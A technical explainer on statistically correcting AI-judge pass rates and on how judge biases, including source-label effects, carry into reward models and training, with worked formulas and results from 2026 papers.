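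People and AI judges both tend to prefer text labelled as human-written, so a panel's agreement with human raters is weak evidence against a label effect. A developer can test for the effect by swapping the labels and comparing the panel's combined scores. To find out which score is more accurate, the developer needs answers whose correctness is known independently of the panel.

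## Calibrating judges on verified answers

To calibrate a judge, a developer measures its errors on answers verified by tests or an answer key, then uses those errors to correct the judge's pass rate on a much larger set of unchecked outputs. The correction can be large. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to multiple-choice law questions and passed 72.3% of them, but only 33.4% were right.

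### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. A developer measures both on a set of verified answers, called the calibration set. Suppose the set has 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. If the judge passes 133 of the right answers, its sensitivity is 0.95. If it fails 48 of the wrong ones, its specificity is 0.80.

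The pass rate on unchecked outputs combines good outputs that the judge rightly passes with bad ones that it wrongly passes:

observed pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Accuracy here is the share of outputs that are actually right. Solving for it gives the error-rate correction:

accuracy = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

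The numerator is the judge's observed pass rate minus the pass rate it would give if every output were bad. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the judge's pass rate on good outputs minus its pass rate on bad ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that can't tell good outputs from bad. If the judge in the example passes 72.5% of unchecked outputs, the corrected accuracy is (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 70%.

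Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI judges and derived a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Such a judge overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above it. With 1,000 unchecked outputs and 200 verified answers, the usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except near 75%. The interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy level.

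The alternative is to subtract the judge's mean error on the verified answers, a method called prediction-powered inference:

accuracy = observed pass rate − (judge's pass rate on verified answers − share of verified answers that are right)

In the example, 140 of the 200 answers (70%) are right. The judge passes 145 (72.5%), of which 133 are right and 12 are wrong. Its mean error is therefore 2.5 points, and subtracting that from the observed 72.5% again gives 70%.

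The error-rate correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the verified and unchecked outputs. The mean-error correction assumes that the judge has the same mean error on both sets, which also depends on the share of answers that are right. If the developer had verified 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the same judge would have passed 95 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Its mean error would be 7.5 points, and the mean-error correction would give an estimate of 65% instead of 70%.

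Lee and colleagues tested this kind of shift by fixing the true accuracy at 50% and varying the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The error-rate correction stayed unbiased. The mean-error correction became biased, so it is safe only if the verified answers are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated.

### Which correction is more precise

When the verified answers are a random sample, the mean-error correction is the better choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of both estimates. Let p be the observed pass rate on n unchecked outputs, a the accuracy, and m the number of verified answers, of which m₁ are right and m₀ are wrong. With se for sensitivity and sp for specificity, the variances are approximately:

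error-rate correction: [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + a² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²

mean-error correction: p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − a)(1 − sp) + a(1 − se) − (p − a)²] / m

Judge calls are inexpensive, so a developer can run enough of them to make p(1 − p)/n very small. The remaining variance comes from the verified answers, and dividing by J² multiplies it by 1.8 when J is 0.75 and by 25 when J is 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the error-rate correction has the higher variance unless the judge is perfect.

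They also examine a tuned version of the mean-error correction:

accuracy = share of verified answers that are right + λ × (judge's pass rate on unchecked outputs − judge's pass rate on verified answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain mean-error correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value falls towards 0 as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge has little effect on the estimate. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method has a lower variance in large samples.

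These are the 95% margins of error for a model that is right 70% of the time, with 200 randomly chosen verified answers and a very large number of unchecked outputs:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified answers alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±5.3 points | ±6.6 points |
| Mean-error correction | ±4.3 points | ±5.2 points |
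| Tuned mean-error correction | ±4.1 points | ±4.6 points |

J is 0.75 in both columns, but the judge in the right-hand column makes its errors mostly on correct answers, which are more common. For that judge, the error-rate correction gives a slightly less precise estimate than ignoring the judge.

Chen and colleagues tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between responses from two anonymous models. They had 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and treated a random tenth as verified. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate had these average widths:

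| Method | Width of interval (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Mean-error correction | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Tuned mean-error correction | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide rules out almost no values. Even with the tuned correction, adding the judges made the interval no narrower than the 41 to 49 verified votes alone would, which is about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were too weak at predicting these votes to help, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46.

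### Two equally good models

Calibration is most likely to go wrong when a developer compares models and the judge treats them differently. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The judge trusts one of them and suspects the other, so it passes more of the trusted model's outputs, both right and wrong:

| | Trusted model | Suspected model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 |
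| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 | |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 | |
| Observed pass rate | 72.5% | 57.5% | 15 points |
| Error-rate correction, separate calibration | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Error-rate correction, pooled calibration | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Mean-error correction, separate calibration | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Mean-error correction, pooled calibration | 77.5% | 62.5% | 15 points |

With separate calibration, each model has its own error rates, and both methods recover the true accuracies. Pooling the verified answers of both models in equal numbers gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.875. The trusted model's corrected accuracy is then (0.725 + 0.875 − 1) / 0.75 = 80%, and the suspected model's is (0.575 + 0.875 − 1) / 0.75 = 60%. The pooled correction makes the bias worse, widening the gap between the models from 15 to 20 percentage points.

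This happens with any error rates that the two models share. The specificity term is the same for both, so it cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

corrected gap = observed gap / J

J is at most 1 for any judge, so correcting both models' scores with shared error rates can't narrow the gap between them and can only widen it. Correcting with the pooled mean error doesn't narrow it either. The judge's mean error is +2.5 points for the trusted model and −12.5 for the suspected one, an average of −5, so this correction adds 5 points to both pass rates and leaves the gap at 15. The corrected average across the two models is right, so a developer who checks only that figure would notice nothing wrong.

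Sharing one calibration across models saves developers from verifying a new set of answers for every new model, but it assumes the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Some statistical tests rely on the same assumption. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses judge verdicts to compare two models and notes that its method fits this setting only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. A judge with expectations about the models breaks that condition.

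The developer must therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each source. The measurements must also use the same label conditions as the scores, because the difference between the two models in the example could come entirely from their names. Error rates from a blind test don't apply to scores given with the names visible, or the reverse. A label doesn't change whether an answer is right, so the developer can reuse the same verified answers under each label and pay only for the extra judge calls.

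### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler showed how shared calibration fails on real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and the judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer. A third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only, as if Gemma were a newcomer with no verified answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

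| Estimate | Maths | Biology | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 | +2.5 | +9.3 |
| Error-rate correction, shared | −8.9 | −33.0 | +12.6 | +20.8 |
| Error-rate correction, separate | −3.7 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −7.3 |
| Tuned mean-error correction, separate | −0.9 | +14.9 | +1.1 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval −49 to −19). The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and 74.6% of Gemma's, which put Gemma behind in the raw pass rates. The correction then divided that gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, making it about 2.6 times as large.

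Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for the lead ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. The judge's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09. The tuned mean-error correction got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval of +6 to +24 missed the true value. When the judge is this weak, the tuned correction relies mostly on the verified answers, so an unlucky draw of questions probably explains much of its error.

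The raw comparison in law was right by coincidence. The judge overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, and the two errors cancelled.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and comparing it between models, before sharing calibration. A large difference is a good reason not to share, but a small difference is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In the example with the trusted and suspected models, J is 0.75 for both, and sharing still creates a gap of 20 points. This can happen because a judge that is more lenient towards one source has higher sensitivity and lower specificity for that source, and the two changes can cancel in J.

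The engineering results show the same problem in real data. The 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, so the check did not flag a problem. But the judge's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, a difference too large to attribute to chance, and the shared correction turned a true lead of 1 point into an apparent lead of 21 points. Developers who suspect a label effect should compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both, along with confidence intervals and a statement of whether the models share calibration.

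Judges that agree closely with people still need these checks. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that used biased judges' raw scores to test for a difference between conditions. On rating scales, studies most often found a difference where none existed when judge and human agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced false findings, but in one case with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81, about 37% of studies still found a difference that wasn't there.

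### How many verified answers are enough

Small calibration sets make the error-rate correction unstable. Thirty verified answers from a model that is right 70% of the time include only about nine wrong ones, and the estimate of specificity depends entirely on those nine. With an observed pass rate of 72.5% and a sensitivity of 0.95, the corrected accuracy is 73% if the judge rejects eight of the nine, but 64% if it rejects six.

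Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum, but for the mean-error correction. Thirty labels are too few to measure specificity. How much a judge adds to them depends on r, the correlation between its scores and the human labels:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − r² × (1 − human labels / all outputs))

With 50 labels, 1,000 outputs and an r² of 0.4, the result is as precise as one from about 81 labels without a judge. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if r² is below 0.2. The developer should also randomly choose which outputs to label, and refine the judge's instructions on different outputs. If the developer refines them on the labelled outputs, the judge will fit those outputs unusually well and its error will look too small.

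Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 verified answers can bring the interval for the corrected accuracy below 10 points. But their example is unusually favourable. It uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 30%, so the corrected accuracy is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0. The lower half of the interval would be negative, and the method cuts it off. At an accuracy of 50%, the interval for this judge is about 18 points wide with 200 verified answers, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 640.

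A better mix of right and wrong answers helps a little. Lee and colleagues suggest verifying about ten of each, estimating the judge's error rates, and then choosing the rest by this rule:

wrong answers / right answers ≈ (1 / observed pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the trusted model, the ratio is 0.76, or about 86 wrong and 114 right answers out of 200. That reduces the margin of error from 5.3 points to about 5.0. The benefit is smaller in practice, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone checks them. If 30% of the answers are wrong, finding 86 wrong ones takes about 287 checks.

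Those checks might be better used to estimate the model's accuracy directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and model. Calibrating the judge saved human labels in only six pairs, compared with checking a random sample of answers. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it saved no labels in any pair.

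A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether calibrating it saves labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been almost as accurate. Calibrating Claude would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly, and calibrating it took about a third fewer labels than direct checking.

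Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected rate to have a lower variance than the same number of human votes alone. To meet this condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 0.85, and higher if the true rate is far from 50%. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

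Both comparisons used the error-rate correction, so they are stronger evidence against that formula than against AI judges. With enough verified answers to set λ reliably, the tuned mean-error correction is never less precise than the verified answers alone, though the gain may be too small to justify the cost of running the judge.

Grouping answers before sampling them can also reduce the error in direct checking. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The stated confidence didn't need to be accurate, because it only determined the groups.

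A developer who only needs to know whether a model passes some threshold can use a statistical test instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and uses them in a test that limits the chance of a false positive.

### When only a range of error rates is known

A developer may have too few verified answers to measure a judge's error rates precisely but enough to set limits on them. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, and could differ between the two models being compared. An observed pass rate of 72.5% then fits any accuracy from 70% (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80) to 90% (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95). A rate of 57.5% fits any accuracy from 50% to 70%. Both ranges include 70%, so the observed gap of 15 points doesn't establish that one model is better.

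In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such limits to get a single estimate. Their method keeps the error rates within the limits and looks for the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that together make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable. The limits can come from earlier experience with the judge, but in the experiments they came from the human labels, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true rate. These ranges narrow as more labels are added.

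On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as the tuned mean-error correction, roughly the same gain as from 10% more labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and setting limits for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

The drawback is that wrong limits cause a bias that more data won't remove. When most outputs are good, a mistake about sensitivity does the most damage, because there are many more good outputs that the judge could wrongly fail. Using limits taken from a trusted model's outputs could therefore lead to a badly wrong assessment of a suspected model whose failures are rare.

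### Modelling the gap between human and AI ratings

Many scores are ratings or preferences with no answer key, but developers can still calibrate them against people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and AI judges respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge also responds to other features of the text:

judge's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ × features

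The features might include length, sentiment or formatting, and each has its own γ. To fit the model, the researchers work out how likely the judge is to give each possible rating and convert these probabilities into an underlying score. They then find the values of β and γ that best predict the human ratings.

A test of the method, called Bridge, used six judges and 20 to 320 human labels. Even without features, the adjusted scores predicted human ratings better than the raw ones. With features, the model showed that judges rated long responses lower than people did and gave less credit for creativity. These are associations in existing data, so they don't establish that length itself lowered a judge's score.

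A source label could be one of the features, but γ would measure only the difference between the label's effect on the judge and its effect on people. Suppose that β is 1 and that an AI label lowers the judge's score by 0.4 and human ratings by 0.3. The model will estimate γ as −0.1 and add back 0.1, so the corrected score will still be 0.3 lower because of the label. Maia Polo and colleagues intend this because they aim to match human preferences. Anyone who wants scores that depend only on content needs human ratings made without the label.

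### When verified answers are easier than real ones

Tests and answer keys exist mostly for short, well-defined tasks, where judges also tend to do better. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on verified answers, but a specificity of only 0.50 on real outputs, because mistakes in them are harder to spot. If 70% of the real outputs are right, the judge will pass 81.5% of them. The error-rate correction gives 82% and the mean-error correction 79%, so neither removes most of the error. The confidence interval won't show this, since it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

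A judge's reliability can vary greatly by subject. In Fiedler's results, when Gemma 4 31B judged Gemma 3's answers, its J was 0.64 in maths, 0.39 in law, 0.37 in engineering and 0.18 in biology. A developer who calibrated on maths, where answers are easy to verify, would have greatly overestimated the judge's reliability in biology. The best protection is to draw the verified answers at random from the real outputs, even if checking them costs more.

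An answer key also verifies only part of an answer. Fiedler's judges had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option, while the key recorded only whether the model chose that option. Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been correct rejections of bad reasoning that happened to end in the right answer.

### When the ground truth is biased

When a task has no tests, developers often use a substitute for test results. *AutoRefine* (2026) calibrates judges of code changes on what later happened to each change, such as whether it was accepted. The paper acknowledges that acceptance reflects more than technical quality. Maintainers usually know who submitted a change, so their opinion of the author may also affect whether they accept it.

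Another substitute is a second AI judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that one of its benchmarks had human reference scores for only 15 of 54 items, each a directory of files. For the other 39, the researchers used scores from a model they had tuned until it was within 0.3 of the human scores on average. A model that close on average can still be consistently biased against one source, and a judge that shares the bias will then look accurate.

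Human labels have the same weakness. Choi and colleagues show that if the labels contain errors, calibration measures agreement with the annotators instead of correctness. Suppose 70% of the suspected model's outputs are right, but annotators who see its name reject a tenth of the right ones and so pass only 63%. Both corrected scores will then move towards 63%, however many labels the developer adds. This would happen even if the judge were perfect and reported 70%.

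Developers can calibrate the annotators too, if some of the outputs have objective tests. An annotator who passes 90% of the right outputs and fails all the wrong ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 1. If that annotator passes 63% of a model's outputs, the error-rate correction gives an estimate of 0.63 / 0.9 = 70% right. As with judges, this works only if the developer measures the annotators' error rates for each source, with the same labels visible. Where no objective test exists, the developer can hide the source from the annotators, but any expectations they form from the writing style will still affect the calibrated score.

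## Correcting the individual scores used in training

Calibration can correct a judge's overall pass rate, but not its individual verdicts. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 grades 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, it passes 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and fails 240 wrong answers and 35 right ones. Calibration recovers the true accuracy of 70%, which is enough to compare models. But in training, the model gets a reward for each answer, so 95 rewards are wrong, and calibration doesn't identify which ones.

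A developer could replace each verdict with the probability that the answer is right, which is 665/725 = 0.92 for a passed answer and 35/275 = 0.13 for a failed one. These rewards average 0.70, the true share of right answers, but they rank the answers as the raw verdicts did, so the 60 wrong answers that passed still get the higher reward.

### How a label effect becomes a style preference

A reward model usually doesn't see the source label that the evaluator saw. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models an AI judge's reward as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the text. A label isn't part of the text, so it can affect the reward only through features of the text that correlate with the label.

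Suppose two models write equally good responses, and evaluators who see the names add 0.4 to the trusted model's score. The suspected model opens 90% of its responses with a stock phrase, and the trusted model opens 10% with it. In 82% of pairs, exactly one response has the phrase, and the response without it wins 59.6% of the time. A reward model given no other feature that distinguishes the responses will learn a penalty for the phrase of ln(59.6/40.4) ≈ 0.39, almost the full label effect. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the penalty would be 0.15.

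The penalty now lowers the reward of any response that opens with the phrase, including responses from the trusted model and from any model that the developer trains later.

Training can then turn a mild preference into a rule. The usual objective, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, also use, rewards high scores but charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A coefficient β sets the size of the charge. The best policy under this objective is:

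new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

If β is 0.1, a penalty of 0.39 multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e^−3.9, or about 0.02. A model that used the phrase half the time would end up using it about 2% of the time, even though evaluators preferred the other source by only 60 to 40. Losing a stock phrase does little harm, but it would be more harmful to lose a habit of admitting uncertainty because the suspected model happened to have it.

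Liu and colleagues showed that reward models pick up such cues. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred responses in a reward model's training data. They then had Gemma 2 9B write 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt, added the phrase to some of them at random, and had the reward model pick the best. It favoured responses with the phrase, which had no bearing on their quality. The phrase was an unusually strong cue, though, because they had added it only to preferred responses in the training data.

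### When a constant penalty cancels

Some training methods compare a model's responses only with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training reinforces each according to its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If four responses have qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 8, their advantages over the average of 6.5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If a suspicious judge takes 0.4 off every response, the average also falls by 0.4, so the advantages stay the same and the scores can still train the model correctly, even though they are unfairly low.

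The penalty doesn't cancel when a score has to reach a fixed threshold. Developers often keep only high-scoring responses as examples for further training. If the threshold is 7, responses with qualities of 6.8, 7.1, 7.3 and 7.6 should yield three examples. After a penalty of 0.4, only the 7.6 response qualifies.

Nor does it cancel when suspicion weighs more heavily on ambiguous responses. In the experiment that told judges what their scores would lead to, verdicts moved more on subtly harmful answers than on openly harmful ones, so uneven shifts are realistic. Here a judge compares two responses by the same model to a borderline medical question:

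| Response | Quality | Penalty | Score | True advantage | Advantage in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Careful answer | 6.5 | 0.9 | 5.6 | +0.25 | −0.15 |

Training now reinforces the refusal. Adding back the average penalty of 0.5 would correct the model's average score but would not change either advantage.

### Correcting scores and pairs

The most direct correction is to score each response under every label and average the results. Suppose the penalties in the table appear only under an AI label, and a human label leaves the scores at 6.0 and 6.5. The averages are 5.95 for the refusal and 6.05 for the careful answer. This restores the right order, but the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.5 because averaging only halves a penalty that appears under one of the two labels. If the human label raised each score by as much as the AI label lowered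 it, the averages would be exactly 6.0 and 6.5. Chae and colleagues found both kinds of judge, so the developer needs unlabelled scores to tell which kind is in use.

Averaging a text's scores under both labels takes twice as many judge calls as hiding the label, but it can remove the penalty a blinded judge applies when it guesses the author from the style. A judge that believes the label it sees stops guessing, so it scores every text once with the full penalty and once without it. This advantage disappears if the judge disbelieves the false label.

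A developer who trains on pairs can drop those whose winner depends on the labels. In Haverals and Martin's second study, swapping the labels changed 32.5% of verdicts, so this filter would have discarded about a third of the data. Most of the discarded pairs will be close ones, which train a reward model to make fine distinctions. *Judging the Judges*, which trains models on rewards from several judges, warns of a similar loss when developers drop responses on which the judges disagree, because the filter could remove a case where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

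Keeping both verdicts is usually better. The reward model isn't given the labels, so the pair appears twice in its training data with identical text, and two conflicting verdicts act as a tie. In the stock-phrase example, the trusted model's responses win 60% of the time under true labels and 40% under swapped ones. Combined, they win 50% of the time, which removes the penalty for the phrase.

Swapping labels works only if an evaluator judges the pair again under the swapped labels. Copying the old verdict onto a relabelled pair doesn't help a reward model that is given only the text. It can help a judge that is also given the labels, because the judge learns from the copies that the same response should win whichever label it carries.

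### Adding counterfactual examples

When the biased cue is in the text itself, swapping labels isn't enough. Liu and colleagues' correction, the robust reward model or RRM, breaks the link between style and winning by reusing responses from other prompts. It adds two kinds of example to the original pairs:

- A response written for the prompt beats a response written for a different prompt, even if the first had originally lost and the second had won.
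- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

If winners in the original data often used bold text, many responses that use it now lose because they are off-topic. The procedure creates 14 new examples for every original. Liu and colleagues sampled half of these and kept the ones that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong. This expanded the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples.

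Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better response, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult conversations and fell by 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label Gemma 2 9B's own responses and trained Gemma on the labels:

| Reward model | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score | Average length (characters) |
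|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN, which corrects only for length | 48.3% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without the ties | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

The trained model clearly improved, but most of the benefit probably came from removing a preference for long answers. Correcting for length alone produced 14.8 of the 19 points gained in win rate and a slightly higher MT-Bench score. AI judges produced both sets of scores, so the gains partly reflect those judges' preferences.

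Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to prove that the added examples remove the effect of style on preference. The original pairs are still in the data with their original verdicts. A flexible reward model could therefore learn to check relevance first and then apply the old style preference whenever both responses are on-topic, as nearly all responses in training are.

Other methods target the on-topic pairs directly. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) combine pairs that differ in a real quality, such as factuality, with pairs that differ mainly in superficial features and are treated as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes these as two strategies, one that strengthens the influence of intended qualities and one that weakens the influence of spurious ones.

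To counter a label effect, a developer could write the same content in the styles of the trusted and suspected models and mark the two versions as a tie. Ties reduce the bias but don't remove it. If the biased pairs split 60–40, adding one tie per biased pair brings the split to 55–45 and cuts the learned gap from 0.41 to 0.20. With nine ties per biased pair, the gap is still 0.04.

### Training judges to ignore a cue

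A developer can also retrain the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test called JudgeBiasBench from response pairs that people had already compared. It has 4,504 items covering 12 biases, including length, citations, a confident tone, majority opinion, order, gender and race. For most of the stylistic biases, an AI model rewrote both responses so that the worse one displayed the feature and the better one didn't. The measure is:

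bias sensitivity = right verdicts that become wrong after the edit / all verdicts that were right before it

Sensitivity ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Accuracy did not predict sensitivity well. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B both judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%.

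The measure exaggerates the bias of the best judges because it counts changes in only one direction. Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence of bias. The benchmark doesn't test source labels. Its closest test adds a statement that 90% of people prefer the worse response, but this can't apply to reward models because they score each text without such remarks.

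To reduce these biases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra losing responses that contained errors and displayed one of the features. They trained judges to choose the original winner anyway:

| Model and training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B judge, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Same judge, trained without bias examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
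| Same judge, trained with bias examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B reward model, ordinary training | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Same reward model, with bias examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Same reward model, with bias examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The retrained judges were more accurate on the edited pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored the added features should have done about equally well on both. The edited pairs weren't simply easier, since Claude did slightly worse on them. More likely, the judges learned to mark the features down. In both the training data and the test, the added feature nearly always favours the wrong response, so a judge that distrusts every citation or confident statement will score well, but it would also penalise good answers that cite their sources.

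The retrained Qwen judge scored slightly lower on four general benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, than the version trained without bias examples. But when bias examples made up half of the training data, its score on one of these benchmarks, RMB, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%, and its bias sensitivity was no lower than when they made up a fifth.

Balancing the cues in training avoids teaching a judge to oppose them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained Qwen3 4B on exam questions that included a made-up claim about what most people choose. The claim pointed to the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so the model gained nothing by following it. When the claim always pointed to a wrong answer in training, the model learned to reject it. The share of answers that stayed unchanged when a claim pointed to the right answer then fell from 90.4% to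 71.2%.

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy under a wrong majority claim rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. But accuracy without any claim also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so much of the gain came from getting better at the questions. The difference between accuracy under right and wrong cues measures the cue's influence more directly:

| Cue | Right cue minus wrong cue, before | After |
|---|---|---|
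| Majority opinion (used in training) | 13.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Expert authority | 9.4 points | 12.3 points |
| Irrelevant information | 32.9 points | −7.5 points |
| Right answer listed first or second | 45.5 points | 49.5 points |

By this measure, the influence of majority opinion fell by about a third, but the influence of authority, the cue most like a source label, did not fall. The test had only 432 questions, so changes of 3 to 5 points could be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training carries over to authority, because accuracy with a wrong authority claim rose from 73.1% to 75.6%, but accuracy with a correct claim rose by more.

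Their reward may also have encouraged the model to go somewhat against the cue. When the cue was wrong, a right answer earned a bonus of γ₁ and following the cue brought a penalty of γ₁. When the cue was right, a wrong answer brought a penalty of γ₂. With two options, being right instead of wrong is therefore worth 1 + 2γ₁ in the first case and 1 + γ₂ in the second. Unless γ₂ is exactly twice γ₁, an unsure model gains by leaning toward the cue or against it.

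### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

For position bias, the obvious training method is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, compared this with a stricter method, which gives a reward only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 22,000 pairs and tested it on pairs with objectively right and wrong answers:

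| Training | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Adding the swapped copies had little effect. *J4R* (2025) plausibly attributes this to ordinary training processing each copy separately, which gives the judge no signal that the two belong together. The joint reward links them, and it cut flips by 8 points.

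However, accuracy in a single order didn't improve. Some verdicts that had flipped with the response order became correct in both orders, but the share that was wrong in both orders also rose, from about 24% to 27%. A consistency filter would keep those errors. Scoring each response separately worked better. A judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained this way ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. It can't be biased by response order, but its absolute scores are open to the threshold problem.

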